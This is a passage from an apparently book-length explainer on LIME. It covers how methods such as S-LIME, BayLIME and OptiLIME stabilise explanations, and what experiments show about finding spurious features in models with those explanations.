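|---|---|---|
| Random forest, one breast cancer case | 0.59 | 0.85 |
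| Random forest, 50 breast cancer cases | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Support vector machine, one breast cancer case | 0.18 | 0.67 |
| Recurrent neural network, 50 sepsis cases | 0.34 | 0.99 |

LIME's explanations were less stable than average for the case that Zhou and colleagues examined most closely. Across 50 cases from the same data, LIME was already fairly stable, and S-LIME improved stability only slightly. The improvement was much larger for the network that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. That network uses 25 measurements at each of 24 time points, so LIME has to choose five features out of 600.

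LIME used only 1,000 copies throughout, while S-LIME could use up to 10,000 for the random forest and up to 100,000 for the sepsis network and the support vector machine. These results therefore do not show how much better the stopping test is than running LIME with more copies. The test's practical advantage is that it takes more copies only where a choice is close. Zhou and colleagues also caution that a linear surrogate with a few features may not suit a recurrent network, however stable the surrogate is.

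### Drawing more useful copies

On images, taking more copies can do almost nothing to stabilize the explanation. Tan and colleagues ran LIME twice on one photograph at its default kernel width, with 16,384 copies each time, and the two explanations had a Jaccard index below 0.4. With 20 patches, as noted earlier, only about one copy in 50,000 keeps at least 19 of them, so a set of 16,384 would contain an average of about 0.33 copies that close to the original.

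When Tan and colleagues switched off the distance weights, LIME became more stable at narrow kernel widths. Removing the penalty on large coefficients also helped, but less. At the default width, their sampling method, GLIME, gave stable explanations with 200 to 400 copies, while LIME's index was still about 0.4 with more than 2,000.

For the version of GLIME that removes patches, this result is weaker evidence than it appears. With 20 patches, only about two in a million of its copies lose a patch at this width, so all 400 would almost certainly be identical to the original. Repeated runs would then agree, but the surrogate could not show which patches matter. The comparison at wider settings is more convincing because the copies differ and GLIME still needs fewer of them than LIME.

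### Adding prior knowledge

BayLIME reduces the variation between runs by combining the new estimate with one that the analyst already had, called the *prior*. For a single feature and a simple kernel, the result is a weighted average:

$$\mu = \frac{\lambda}{\lambda + m}\,\mu_0 + \frac{m}{\lambda + m}\,\hat\beta$$

The prior estimate is $\mu_0$, and $\hat\beta$ is the weight fitted to the new copies. Confidence in the prior is expressed as an equivalent number of earlier copies, $\lambda$, and $m$ is the effective number of new copies.

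Suppose $\lambda$ is 300 and $m$ is 100, so the prior counts for three quarters of BayLIME's estimate. Two LIME runs estimate a feature's weight as 0.10 and 0.50. With a prior of 0.30, BayLIME moves these much closer together, to 0.25 and 0.35. With a mistaken prior of 0.80, it gives 0.625 and 0.725, which are just as close but both higher than either LIME estimate. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a bad prior could make explanations "consistently and robustly bad". They reply that a prior is evidence, and that analysts should not discard evidence without a good reason.

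Zhao and colleagues tested consistency by explaining house-price predictions 200 times and measuring the agreement between the explanations with Kendall's W. When LIME used fewer than 200 perturbed copies of the input, its explanations agreed very little. BayLIME was more consistent with an informative prior, but indistinguishable from LIME without one. The informative prior helps most when the model is slow to query. Zhao and colleagues' image classifier took about 20 seconds to process 100 copies, and three LIME runs of that size gave visibly different explanations of why it had labelled a photograph "Bernese mountain dog".

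A prior can come from explanations of similar cases, from another explanation method, or from a tool that tests the model directly. Zhao and colleagues tested the last kind on image classifiers with *backdoors*, hidden patterns that an attacker has trained the model to react to, so they knew what a correct explanation should highlight. The prior came from a detection tool that tries to reconstruct the pattern. For one type of attack, the reconstruction did not overlap with the real pattern, yet BayLIME still matched the pattern slightly better than LIME did (overlap scores of 0.406 and 0.385). An imperfect prior can therefore help, and this one may have done so because it was close to the right place.

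The choice of prior also affects later tests. A prior taken from explanations of similar cases makes the explanations of those cases more alike, and one taken from another method makes the two methods agree more. An analyst who has used such a prior cannot count the resulting agreement as independent support.

### Replacing random copies with real cases

DLIME, a method by Zafar and Khan, fits the surrogate to real training data instead of random samples. It groups the training data into clusters of similar rows, uses the nearest neighbours of the case being explained to choose a cluster, and fits the surrogate to the rows in that cluster. It therefore always gives the same explanation for a case if the training data is the same.

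Visani and colleagues object that the surrogate may approximate the model badly where there are few training rows, and repeating the procedure would never reveal this. The method also requires access to the training data. Using real rows also reintroduces the correlations between features, so the surrogate may give weight to a feature that the model does not use. Independent sampling prevents this mistake.

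### How a wider neighbourhood buys stability

Widening the kernel can also make LIME more stable, because it gives more copies a meaningful weight. Visani and colleagues add that the slope of a line is easier to estimate when the points are spread out. However, a straight line usually fits a curved model less well over a wider range.

They tested this on a model with a single input that followed a wavy curve. As the kernel widened, the Coefficients Stability Index rose and R² fell. This pattern held for every point they tried, but it is not mathematically guaranteed. The statistical argument assumes that the line's errors stay the same size, but near a point on a smooth curve the errors shrink as the neighbourhood does. On images, Tan and colleagues found that LIME was neither stable nor faithful at narrow kernel widths.

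Stability alone is a poor goal because an explanation can be stable without being local. When LIME explains a prediction from tabular data without binning the features, it draws its perturbed copies from the same distribution whatever the case. If the kernel is wide enough to weight all the copies equally, every case gets the same explanation. With enough copies, that explanation would also hardly vary between runs, but it would describe the model's overall behaviour rather than its behaviour near the case.

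OptiLIME, Visani and colleagues' method, is a compromise between stability and fit. The analyst first chooses an acceptable R², such as 0.9. The program then tries several random kernel widths and uses the results to search for the widest kernel that still reaches that R². In their example, it tried 20 random widths and made 40 further attempts, so one explanation required many runs of LIME. Zhou and colleagues object that this does not make LIME more stable at any given width. Another weakness, described earlier, is that R² can be high for copies that are far from the case.

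Visani and colleagues applied OptiLIME to a model that predicts the risk of death from health records. One more year of age added 3.56 points to the predicted risk of a 65-year-old but only 0.79 to that of a 49-year-old. A kernel wide enough to cover the whole population would have given both people the same figure.

### A nearly identical case

If two applicants differ only slightly, most people would expect similar explanations. One way to test this is to compare the change in the explanation with the change in the case:

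$$L(x) = \max_{x' \text{ near } x} \frac{\lVert \xi(x) - \xi(x') \rVert}{\lVert x - x' \rVert}$$

Here $\xi(x)$ is the list of weights for the case $x$, and the double bars denote the size of a difference. A high value of this *local Lipschitz measure* means a small change in the case can greatly alter the explanation. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola studied the robustness of explanations to altered inputs in 2018. Zhao and colleagues, who cite that work, say such maximums are very difficult to compute. When they measured robustness to the kernel width instead of the case, they took the median of the ratio over 5,000 random pairs of widths. A median is easier to estimate than a maximum, but it describes typical behaviour and can miss the worst case.

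Correct explanations can also have a high ratio. A lender's model might consider only debt for people who earn less than €30,000, with a weight of −0.8, and only savings for everyone else, with a weight of 0.6. If two applicants earn €29,950 and €30,050, correct explanations of their scores use different features, and the distance between the weights is $\sqrt{0.8^2 + 0.6^2} = 1$. With income in thousands, the applicants are 0.1 apart, so the ratio is 10. If they were only €10 apart, on either side of the threshold, it would be 100. A method that gave these applicants similar explanations would be more stable but less accurate.

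The analyst can query the model to check whether the explanations should differ. They should if changing the debt affects only the first applicant's score and changing the savings affects only the second's. Repeating each explanation several times is also worthwhile, because LIME draws new copies for the second applicant. If two runs on the same applicant differ as much as runs on different applicants, the difference between the two applicants' explanations may be sampling noise.

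Khadka, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *ABLE*, measured this kind of stability on credit card data. They trained three neural networks to predict default, added a little random noise to each of 100 test cases, and compared the five most important features before and after. They repeated everything with ten seeds. The table gives the results for LIME.

| Model | Accuracy | Stability (Jaccard index) | Fidelity (R²) |
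|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 0.816 | 0.800 | 0.412 |
| TabNet | 0.817 | 0.899 | 0.831 |
| TabTransformer | 0.817 | 1.000 | 0.385 |

Swapping one feature out of five lowers the score by only a third of a point. If every changed list had just one feature swapped, an average of 0.8 would mean that 60% of the lists had changed. The TabTransformer results are more worrying because LIME never changed its five features, yet its surrogate reproduced the network's predictions worst of the three. Anyone who tested only stability would have trusted its explanations most.

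Khadka and colleagues' method, ABLE, focuses on the boundary where the predicted class changes. It creates 150 points near the case, pushes each one just far enough to change the prediction, then pushes it back until the prediction returns to the original class. This produces a pair of points on either side of the boundary, and ABLE fits a linear classifier to all the pairs. The explanation therefore describes what separates the two classes, even when the case is some distance from the boundary.

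Across 18 combinations of data and model, the four versions of ABLE had average stability scores between 0.901 and 0.932, compared with 0.878 for LIME and 0.903 for GLIME. Three of these versions need access to the model's gradients, so they do not work on a black box. The fourth needs only queries, and it was no more stable than GLIME. Its average fidelity was much higher than GLIME's, at 0.831 against 0.502, but Khadka and colleagues tested each method in its own neighbourhood, so the two scores were measured over different regions.

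### Another equally accurate model

Zhou and colleagues also trained a support vector machine and a neural network on the breast cancer data. Both classified more than 90% of new cases correctly, but S-LIME selected different features for each model when explaining the same case. Better sampling cannot remove this difference, because the two models may really use different measurements to reach similar predictions. Zhou and colleagues note that even two models with the same design can learn to rely on different correlations if their training starts from different random values.

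Such disagreement gives developers useful information about the models, but it also means that the reasons given to an applicant may depend on which of several equally good models the lender happened to choose. This complicates the lender's legal duty to give reasons. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) examines whether Shapley values stay consistent across repeated runs of a model that predicts credit card default. It notes that researchers have paid little attention to this question, even though SHAP is popular in credit risk.

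An analyst can test stability by retraining the model several times and explaining each version's predictions for the same cases. It makes sense to compare only cases where the versions agree on the prediction, and to use enough perturbed copies of each case to keep sampling noise small. If a feature appears in the explanations for only some versions, the analyst can say that those versions relied on it, but not that any accurate model would.

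The choice of model also affects how stable its explanations are. *Measuring the Fragility of Trust* (2026) calculates a stability index, where higher means more stable, for LIME's explanations of four models built from decision trees. On German credit data, the random forest scored 0.791, CatBoost 0.713, XGBoost 0.654 and LightGBM 0.636. The paper concludes that random forests give the most stable LIME explanations and LightGBM the most fragile, but its results for telecom customers do not fully support this. CatBoost scored lowest on that data, and all four scores were between 0.80 and 0.83, with differences no larger than the reported standard deviations.

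### Another explanation method

Different methods often disagree about the same model. *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (2025) compares six methods on German credit data, including LIME and three versions of SHAP. The SHAP versions all gave the same ten most important features, and LIME's top ten included six of them. That overlap may be little better than chance. If there were 20 features to choose from, two random lists of ten would share five on average. The agreement among the SHAP versions is not strong evidence of stability, because they all estimate the same quantity.

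The paper rates LIME the most stable of the six methods on this data. By contrast, *Measuring the Fragility of Trust* reports lower stability scores for LIME than for SHAP on all its data sets, which also include German credit. The papers use different measures and may have tested different models, so neither result shows that one method is more stable in general.

Some disagreement arises because the methods measure different things. Suppose a model gives a score of 1 to anyone with a high income or a guarantor, and 0 to everyone else. An applicant has both. The Shapley value of each feature is 0.5, because whichever is added first raises the score from 0 to 1 and the second adds nothing. LIME with a narrow kernel might give a copy of the applicant without one of the features a weight of 0.1, and a copy without either a weight of 0.01. Each feature's coefficient in the surrogate is then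 only 0.09.

Both results are correct. LIME gives the guarantor a low weight because losing the guarantor alone would not change this applicant's score. The Shapley values divide the credit for the score between the two features that could have produced it. An applicant worried about losing her guarantor needs LIME's result here, but two weights close to zero would mislead someone asking which features led to the approval.

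The difference comes from how the methods weight their copies. Tan and colleagues show that KernelSHAP, the version of SHAP that works with any model, fits a linear surrogate as LIME does, but with different weights and no penalty on large coefficients. With ten features, KernelSHAP gives a weight of 0.1 to a copy that has lost one feature and to a copy that has kept only one, but about 0.0014 to a copy with half its features. LIME's weights always fall as more features are removed, so nearly empty copies count least.

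An analyst who finds that two methods disagree should first check whether they used the same features, the same stand-in for an absent feature and enough copies. If they did, the analyst can test the model directly by removing the disputed feature alone, and then together with the features that might substitute for it. This will often show which answer fits the reader's question. Averaging the two lists would not help, because the average of 0.09 and 0.5 does not answer either question.

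## Using explanations to find faults in a model

A model can score well in testing and still fail in use because it relies on a *spurious feature*, one that predicts the label only in the data its developers collected. Ribeiro and colleagues repeat an example from Kaufman and colleagues, in which patients' ID numbers correlated strongly with the outcome a model had to predict. The correlation also held in the validation data, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out that validation and test data often share the spurious correlations of the training data, which makes a model look better than it is.

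An ID number would immediately look out of place in a list of reasons for one patient's prediction. But the list may omit a spurious feature, or the reader may not recognise it as a fault.

### From a suspicion to a repaired model

A developer who uses LIME to look for faults works through six steps.

1. Pick a set of cases that covers much of what the model does.
2. Read their explanations and note any feature that should have nothing to do with the answer.
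3. Turn the oddity into a definite suspicion, such as "the model treats this hospital's tag as a sign of arthritis".
4. Remove or alter the suspected feature in the model's input and query the model again.
5. If the suspicion holds, take the feature out of the training data and retrain.
6. Compare the old and new models on data from a different source.

For the fourth step, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, supply a useful measure. They add the suspected feature to inputs that lack it and count how often the prediction switches to the class they suspect, $j$:

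$$\text{spurious score} = P\bigl(\text{prediction is } j \text{ with the feature added} \,\big|\, \text{prediction was not } j \text{ without it}\bigr)$$

Suppose an engineer pastes a hospital tag onto 200 X-rays that the model had called healthy, and 180 of them switch to "arthritis", giving a score of 0.90. Adebayo and colleagues count a model as reliant on a feature if the score is above 0.85 and as free of it if the score is below 0.1. Calculating the score does not involve an explanation, but the engineer has to know what to paste, and she can get that idea from LIME.

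*Local Surrogate (LIME)* recommends trying different kernel settings and seeing whether the explanations make sense, but this is risky when looking for faults in a model. A faithful explanation of a faulty model may make no sense, and a developer who adjusts the kernel until it does will hide the fault from herself. It is safer to choose the kernel width by checking fidelity and whether repeated runs agree, before using any explanations to look for faults.

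### A classifier that learned from message headers

The best-known example uses 20 Newsgroups, a collection of posts from internet discussion groups. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a support vector machine to tell posts about Christianity from posts about atheism by their words. It labelled 94.0% of the test posts correctly. But LIME's explanation of one prediction listed "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have no connection with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were about atheism. Removing the message headers did not solve the problem, because the classifier then relied on the names of people who posted often.

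Reading the posts had not been enough to expose this. In an experiment by Groce and colleagues, participants looked at many of a classifier's mistakes on the same collection and missed its serious problems. According to Ribeiro and colleagues, many researchers had also published classifiers for this task without realising that these would not work elsewhere.

To test the classifier on other text, Ribeiro and colleagues collected 819 web pages on each subject from DMOZ, a directory of websites, and other lists compiled by people. They also trained a second classifier after removing many of the unsuitable words by hand.

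| Classifier | Accuracy on newsgroup test posts | Accuracy on new web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Half the web pages belonged to each class, so guessing would have been right 50% of the time, and the original classifier was barely better than that. Cleaning lowered accuracy by 5.4 percentage points on the test posts and raised it by 11.7 points on the web pages. A developer who saw only the test-post results would have concluded that cleaning had damaged the model. Accuracy on the original test set should fall when a developer removes a feature that was spuriously helpful there, so the sixth step needs data from another source.

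The cleaned classifier was still 19.6 points less accurate on web pages than on newsgroup posts. Some of the gap may reflect real differences between web pages and posts, and some may come from spurious words that nobody removed. The accuracy figures don't show how much each contributes.

### Picking cases that cover many features

Few people will read more than a handful of explanations, so it matters which ones they see. The word "Posting" occurs in 22% of posts, which is unusually common for a fault, but six randomly chosen posts would still all lack it about 23% of the time ($0.78^6 \approx 0.23$). A random sample of that size would miss rarer faults more often.

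Ribeiro and colleagues therefore propose a rule, *submodular pick*, for choosing cases whose explanations together mention as many important features as possible. LIME with this rule is SP-LIME. The program first explains every candidate case and puts the sizes of the weights, ignoring their signs, into a table $W$ with a row for each case and a column for each feature. For text, the importance of feature $j$ is

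$$I_j = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i W_{ij}}$$

The coverage of a set of cases $V$ is the total importance of all the features that appear in at least one of their explanations:

$$c(V) = \sum_{j} I_j \quad \text{over every } j \text{ with } W_{ij} > 0 \text{ for some } i \text{ in } V$$

The reader sets a budget $B$, the number of explanations she is willing to read, and the program looks for the set of $B$ cases with the highest coverage. Checking every possible set would take too long, so the program adds one case at a time, always the one that raises coverage most. This guarantees at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible coverage.

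Take four invented posts and a budget of two.

| Post | Posting | Host | Re | Christ | Bible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.17 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Importance | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Posts 1 and 2 each cover 1.6, post 3 covers 1.4 and post 4 covers 1.0. If the program breaks the tie by taking post 1, post 2 would add nothing, because post 1 already covers its words, while post 3 would add 0.5 and post 4 would add 1.0. The program therefore takes post 4 next, although it had the lowest coverage at the start. The reader sees two header words and two religious words, but not "Re".

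The rule favours faults that affect many cases. A word with a weight of 0.25 in a single post has an importance of 0.5, and one with the same weight in 100 posts has an importance of 5. The square root reduces the difference, but with a small budget the rule still covers common words first, and the reader may never see a fault that affects a few unusual cases. The rule also requires an explanation for every candidate, which takes 50 minutes for 1,000 posts at three seconds each. Ribeiro and colleagues did not extend it to images, where the program would need to recognise that patches in different pictures show the same thing.

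They first tested the rule on simulated users. They added ten artificial words to product reviews. In the training and validation data, each word appeared in 10% of one class and 20% of the other, but in the test data it appeared equally often in both. They then trained pairs of random forests whose validation accuracy was within 0.1% but whose test accuracy differed by at least 5%. The simulated user marked every artificial word that appeared in the explanations and chose the forest with fewer predictions that depended on marked words. SP-LIME led to the right choice most often, and its advantage over randomly picked LIME explanations was largest when the user saw only a few cases. This is good evidence that the rule shows users spurious words, but the test didn't measure whether a person would recognise them as spurious, because the simulated user always did.

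### Crowd workers as fault finders

In their next experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues replaced the simulated user with workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The workers knew the basics of religion but were not experts in machine learning. Each worker saw the original and cleaned newsgroup classifiers side by side, with explanations of up to six words for six posts, and chose the one they thought would do better in the real world. The experiment had four settings with 100 workers in each. The explanations came from either LIME or a simpler "greedy" method, which deletes the most influential words until the prediction changes, and the posts came from either submodular pick or random selection.

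Workers were good at identifying the better classifier in all four settings. Submodular pick helped them considerably, and LIME did better than the greedy method with both ways of picking posts. Anyone choosing by test accuracy would have picked the wrong classifier.

No group chose between the classifiers without explanations, so the experiment can't show how much the explanations added to the posts and predictions. *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations* (2021) also warns that people's prior beliefs can distort experiments in which they pick the better of two models. The better classifier here, the cleaned one, used words that people associate with religion, so a worker who simply preferred familiar words would have scored well. Ribeiro and colleagues did not include a pair in which the worse model used the more plausible words. For example, a hospital's model might rely on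 the name of a specialist clinic, which would sound medically sensible but be useless at a hospital that organises its clinics differently.

In another experiment, workers repaired the original classifier. Each worker saw ten-word explanations for ten posts and marked the words to delete. Ten workers took part in the first round, and Ribeiro and colleagues trained a new classifier for each of them. Five new workers then cleaned each of those ten classifiers, producing 50, and a final round produced 250. Accuracy on the web pages improved even though the workers did not know the pages existed, and it improved more when SP-LIME chose the posts than when they were chosen at random. A round took 3.6 minutes on average, so three workers in succession needed just under 11 minutes to produce a classifier that generalised much better.

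With SP-LIME, each sequence of three workers removed 200 words on average, compared with 157 when the posts were chosen at random. Of those 200, 174 were selected by at least half the workers and 68 by all of them. A worker saw at most 100 words in a round, so three workers saw at most 300 and deleted at least two thirds of them. They may have been removing nearly everything that did not sound religious, rather than singling out a few faults. That strategy works for header words and people's names. A comparison group that deleted words at random, or from a plain list of the vocabulary, would have shown how much of the improvement was due to LIME.

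Even so, this is the most useful of the 2016 experiments for a developer, because it went through the whole procedure and measured the result on outside data. Most other studies stop once someone has noticed a problem.

### Wolves, huskies and snow

Ribeiro and colleagues also deliberately trained a bad image classifier. They chose 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, and trained a logistic regression on features from an early layer of an image network. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of what the animal looked like.

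The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They saw ten predictions, eight of them correct. In the other two, the classifier labelled a wolf without snow "husky" and a husky in snow "wolf". The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. Then they saw the same pictures with LIME's explanations and answered the same questions. Three evaluators read the answers and decided by majority whether each student had mentioned snow or the background.

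| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the bad classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

At least 13 students must have added snow to their answers, so random fluctuation is an unlikely cause. But the design does not rule out other causes. The same students answered both times, and by the second time they had thought about the pictures for longer. Being asked the same questions again after seeing something new may also have suggested that their first answer was wrong. A control group that looked at the ten pictures twice without explanations would have shown how much these effects mattered. Nearly half the students had mentioned snow before they saw any explanation, although they had other guesses too.

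Every student saw a bad classifier, so becoming more suspicious was always the right response. To test whether explanations help people judge which classifiers to trust, an experiment also needs a sound one. The fault was also unusually easy to see, because snow fills whole patches of a picture, LIME can highlight it, and anyone can see that it is not part of a wolf.

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021) repeated the husky and wolf task with a baseline group. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), a thesis that describes the same experiment, reports 242 participants and an equal mix of correct and incorrect predictions. Three methods made people significantly better than the baseline at predicting the classifier's answers: Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad, which both use the network's gradients, and occlusion, which covers parts of the picture and records how the prediction changes. Occlusion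 is the closest to LIME, so the result gives the 2016 finding some indirect support. No method beat the baseline on ordinary failures of a classifier for ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. Explanations seem to have helped when one simple rule accounted for the classifier's behaviour.

### Faults that nobody suspects

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) tested 15 attribution methods, including LIME, on a network with a planted fault. They trained the network on pictures that showed every bird against the sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. It then sorted pictures of empty sky and bamboo with 97% accuracy, so it had clearly learned the backgrounds. They compared each method's explanations of the network's predictions with a mask that gave all the weight to the background. On an index where identical images score 1,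 LIME scored 0.59 and the best method 0.70. With a more lenient mask, which took account of how each method explained the background without an animal, LIME scored 0.88.

LIME can therefore point to a faulty background, but it did not help find wrong labels in the training data. Adebayo and colleagues flipped 10% of the labels and compared the explanation of a mislabelled picture with the explanation from a network that had learned the correct label. The similarity between the two ranged from 0.73 to 0.99 across all the methods, so someone reading the explanations would have had little chance of picking out the mislabelled pictures.

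Adebayo and colleagues also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling animal classifiers, but they showed them explanations from three gradient-based methods, not LIME. On a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely), the median willingness to recommend the classifier with the background fault was 2 or 3, depending on the method. Most participants noticed that the explanations did not highlight what they expected, yet some still recommended the classifier. For the other faults, participants relied mainly on whether the predicted breeds were right. The researchers concede that this may be because people can judge dog breeds for themselves.

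The scoring experiment compared each explanation with a fault the researchers already knew, but a developer usually does not know what fault to look for. In 2022, Adebayo and colleagues designed experiments around this difference. They planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in X-rays of hands and knees and in pictures of dogs. They tested six methods, not including LIME: four gradient-based attribution methods, a method that ranks training examples by their influence on a prediction, and TCAV, which measures a network's sensitivity to a concept the user names.

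When a faulty model received tagged X-rays of hands, the four attribution methods mostly marked the tag, with similarities to the ideal answer of 0.65 to 0.81. With a blurred background, the similarities fell to between 0.13 and 0.21. The methods also produced false alarms, highlighting the tag when a sound model ignored it. In those cases, similarity to the answer that would be right for a *faulty* model was still between 0.46 and 0.61. *Feature salience* (2026), which reports experiments with watermarks and lightness, makes the related claim that explanations depend more on what stands out in a picture than on what is informative for the task.

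Those false alarm figures cannot be assumed to hold for LIME, which, unlike gradient-based methods, tests the tag by removing it. LIME should therefore give a tag that the model ignores a weight near zero, unless the fill that replaces it affects the prediction.

The problem of the unknown fault fully applies to LIME, however, because LIME makes all its copies of an X-ray by deleting parts of it. If the X-ray has no hospital tag, none of the copies has one either, so the explanation cannot mention it. Likewise, the explanation of a post cannot mention a word that the post doesn't contain. Faults are easier to find with tables. Every row has a value in every column, so a spurious column such as an ID number could appear in the explanation of any case.

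Adebayo and colleagues then ran an experiment with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. They warned only some participants about possible spurious signals. The table gives participants' median willingness to recommend a dog classifier, on the same scale from 1 to 5.

| Help | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
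|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Without a warning, no group rejected the faulty model. Among the warned groups, only the participants using TCAV did. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods are ineffective against unknown faults, but the median ratings are slightly more favorable to the methods. People who saw only predictions rated the sound and faulty models equally, while unwarned users of SmoothGrad or TCAV rated the faulty one a point lower, at "undecided". That might be enough to make a careful developer look further, but not enough to stop a release.

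*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the pessimistic conclusion and argues that some explanation methods may detect unknown spurious correlations. Like Adebayo and colleagues, it compares explanations from models with and without the fault. A developer with a single suspect model has no fault-free version to compare it with, so success in such a comparison would not show that she could find the fault by reading her model's explanations alone.

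### Experts who explain the fault away

Readers may find a reason to accept a fault even when it is plainly visible. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company examine a model that predicted whether people earned more than \$50,000. None used LIME; each used either SHAP or a generalized additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each feature and so needs no surrogate.

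The researchers had built six common problems into the data or the questions. In one, they replaced the age of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average, as careless handling of missing values might do. The model's predictions then jumped at that age. Only four of the 11 participants questioned this, and one participant said that "the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense". Only one noticed that the data listed the same kind of employer under three names. On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems, although they rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. However, eight realised that explanations of 20 misclassified people were not enough to work out how to improve the model.

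Kaur and colleagues followed this with a survey of 197 data scientists. Some saw the real charts, and others saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared to matter most. The false charts lowered people's confidence that the model was reasonable, but did not significantly change how many people voiced a suspicion or how ready people thought the model was for deployment. About two thirds of all participants rated the model as ready.

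These results are relevant to LIME because people misread the charts, and LIME's bar charts can easily be misread in the same way. The results do not show how often that would happen. The newsgroup workers had the narrow task of striking out words that did not belong. Kaur's data scientists, by contrast, had to answer general questions about a model, and many treated the explanation as evidence that the model was sound. A developer who wants colleagues to find faults should probably ask them to mark suspicious features rather than say whether the model looks reasonable.

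The evidence in more recent work remains mixed. *CoAX* (2026), which studies how people reason with attributions like those from SHAP and LIME, cites several large experiments in which explanations did not help, and could even make people worse at detecting a model's mistakes. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) reviews experiments showing that clearly incorrect explanations can harm people's performance, but notes that these experiments measured how accurately people and models worked together. They did not test whether people understood the model, which they would need to do to find its faults.

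*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses an experiment by Lai and Tan that used LIME. Participants had to detect deceptive texts, and some saw words highlighted by LIME while others saw words highlighted at random. They were making decisions rather than looking for faults in a model, but the newsgroup and husky experiments would have benefited from a control like the random highlights. The paper also suggests testing people without explanations first, to find out what they already know and which information would add to it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that evaluations with experts doing their real work are still rare, so there is little evidence about how well LIME works for the developers most likely to use it.

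### Would a complete list of reasons help?

Molnar's view in the earlier edition that debugging needs all the reasons is partly right, because a short list can hide a fault. Kaur and colleagues planted such a fault by recording people's education twice, once as a category and once as a number. When a model splits its reliance between two versions of the same feature, each looks less important. Suppose education would have had a weight of 0.30 as a single feature but instead has two weights of 0.15, and three other features have weights of 0.20, 0.18 and 0.16. An explanation with $K = 3$ leaves education out, while one with $K = 5$ includes both versions.

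Raising K requires no extra queries, so a developer has little reason to stop at the one or two causes that suit a refused applicant. But features far down the list have small weights, and repeated runs are more likely to give different results for them. A reader may also check ten words carefully but skim a hundred.

Reading explanations of more cases can reveal what a short list omits in any single case. Retraining the model also does this, and may be the better answer to Molnar. After the newsgroup workers deleted the strongest spurious words, the next classifier had to rely on others, which then appeared in the ten-word lists. Over three rounds, these short lists led workers to remove about 200 words. Only someone who can retrain the model can use this method, so an outside auditor needs long lists more than the developer does.

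But a larger K or more cases cannot add a feature that the analyst did not give the surrogate, such as an overall blur when the features are patches. A complete list also doesn't ensure that anyone will notice the fault. SHAP gives every feature a number, and the gradient-based methods that Adebayo and colleagues tested give one to every pixel. People using those methods had all the reasons, in Molnar's sense, but still missed most of the faults because they didn't know which reasons were bad.

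Some models produce explanations in a form that makes this judgement easier. A concept bottleneck model first identifies which named concepts are present in a picture, then makes its prediction from those concepts alone. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) describes six sessions in which computer science students marked concepts as spurious. The procedure resembles the newsgroup clean-up, but it does not use LIME, and it requires the developer to have chosen a concept bottleneck model.

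### Finding a fault and ruling one out

A developer can show that a model has a fault by finding an odd word in an explanation, deleting it from the text and checking that the prediction changes. Explanations without odd words are much weaker evidence that the model is sound, because a sample can miss a rare fault. If a spurious hospital tag appears on 1% of X-rays, ten randomly chosen X-rays will all lack it about 90% of the time, and 100 will all lack it 37% of the time. The developer would need about 300 to have a 95% chance of including one with the tag. This assumes that she would recognise the tag as a fault as soon as LIME marked it, which many of the participants in these experiments might not have done.

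Someone who did not build the model also has to consider that the developer may have manipulated its explanations to hide faults. Reading more explanations would not help if the developer had manipulated them all.

A developer can still plant a fault in a model to learn how much it means when explanations reveal none. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes how Bastings and colleagues do this for text classifiers. They add known shortcut words to the training data, verify that the trained model uses them, and check whether the explanations rank those words near the top. A developer could train a copy of her model this way and give its explanations to colleagues who do not know about the planted words. If the colleagues miss the words, their failure to find a fault in the real model is very weak evidence that it has none.

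If reviewers find faults planted in a model as a test, its developer has some reason to think that they would also have noticed other faults of the same kind. Their success gives her no reason to think they would notice a model relying on a blurred background, a plausible but spurious word or a pattern that depends on several features together. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) warns that current tests might not carry over to real situations, and proposes a shared collection of misleading data sets and faulty models for testing explanation methods. Testing the model on data from another hospital or website can reveal that something is wrong even when nobody has spotted an odd feature or guessed the cause, provided that the spurious correlation does not hold there too.

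## Tracing a language model's answer to parts of its prompt

A language model produces text, rather than a class or a score like the models in the preceding sections. It writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, often using documents that a search program has placed in its prompt. Someone who doubts a sentence in the answer may want to know which passages led the model to write it. Asking the model for citations is not a reliable way to find out, because the model generates those too and they may be wrong.

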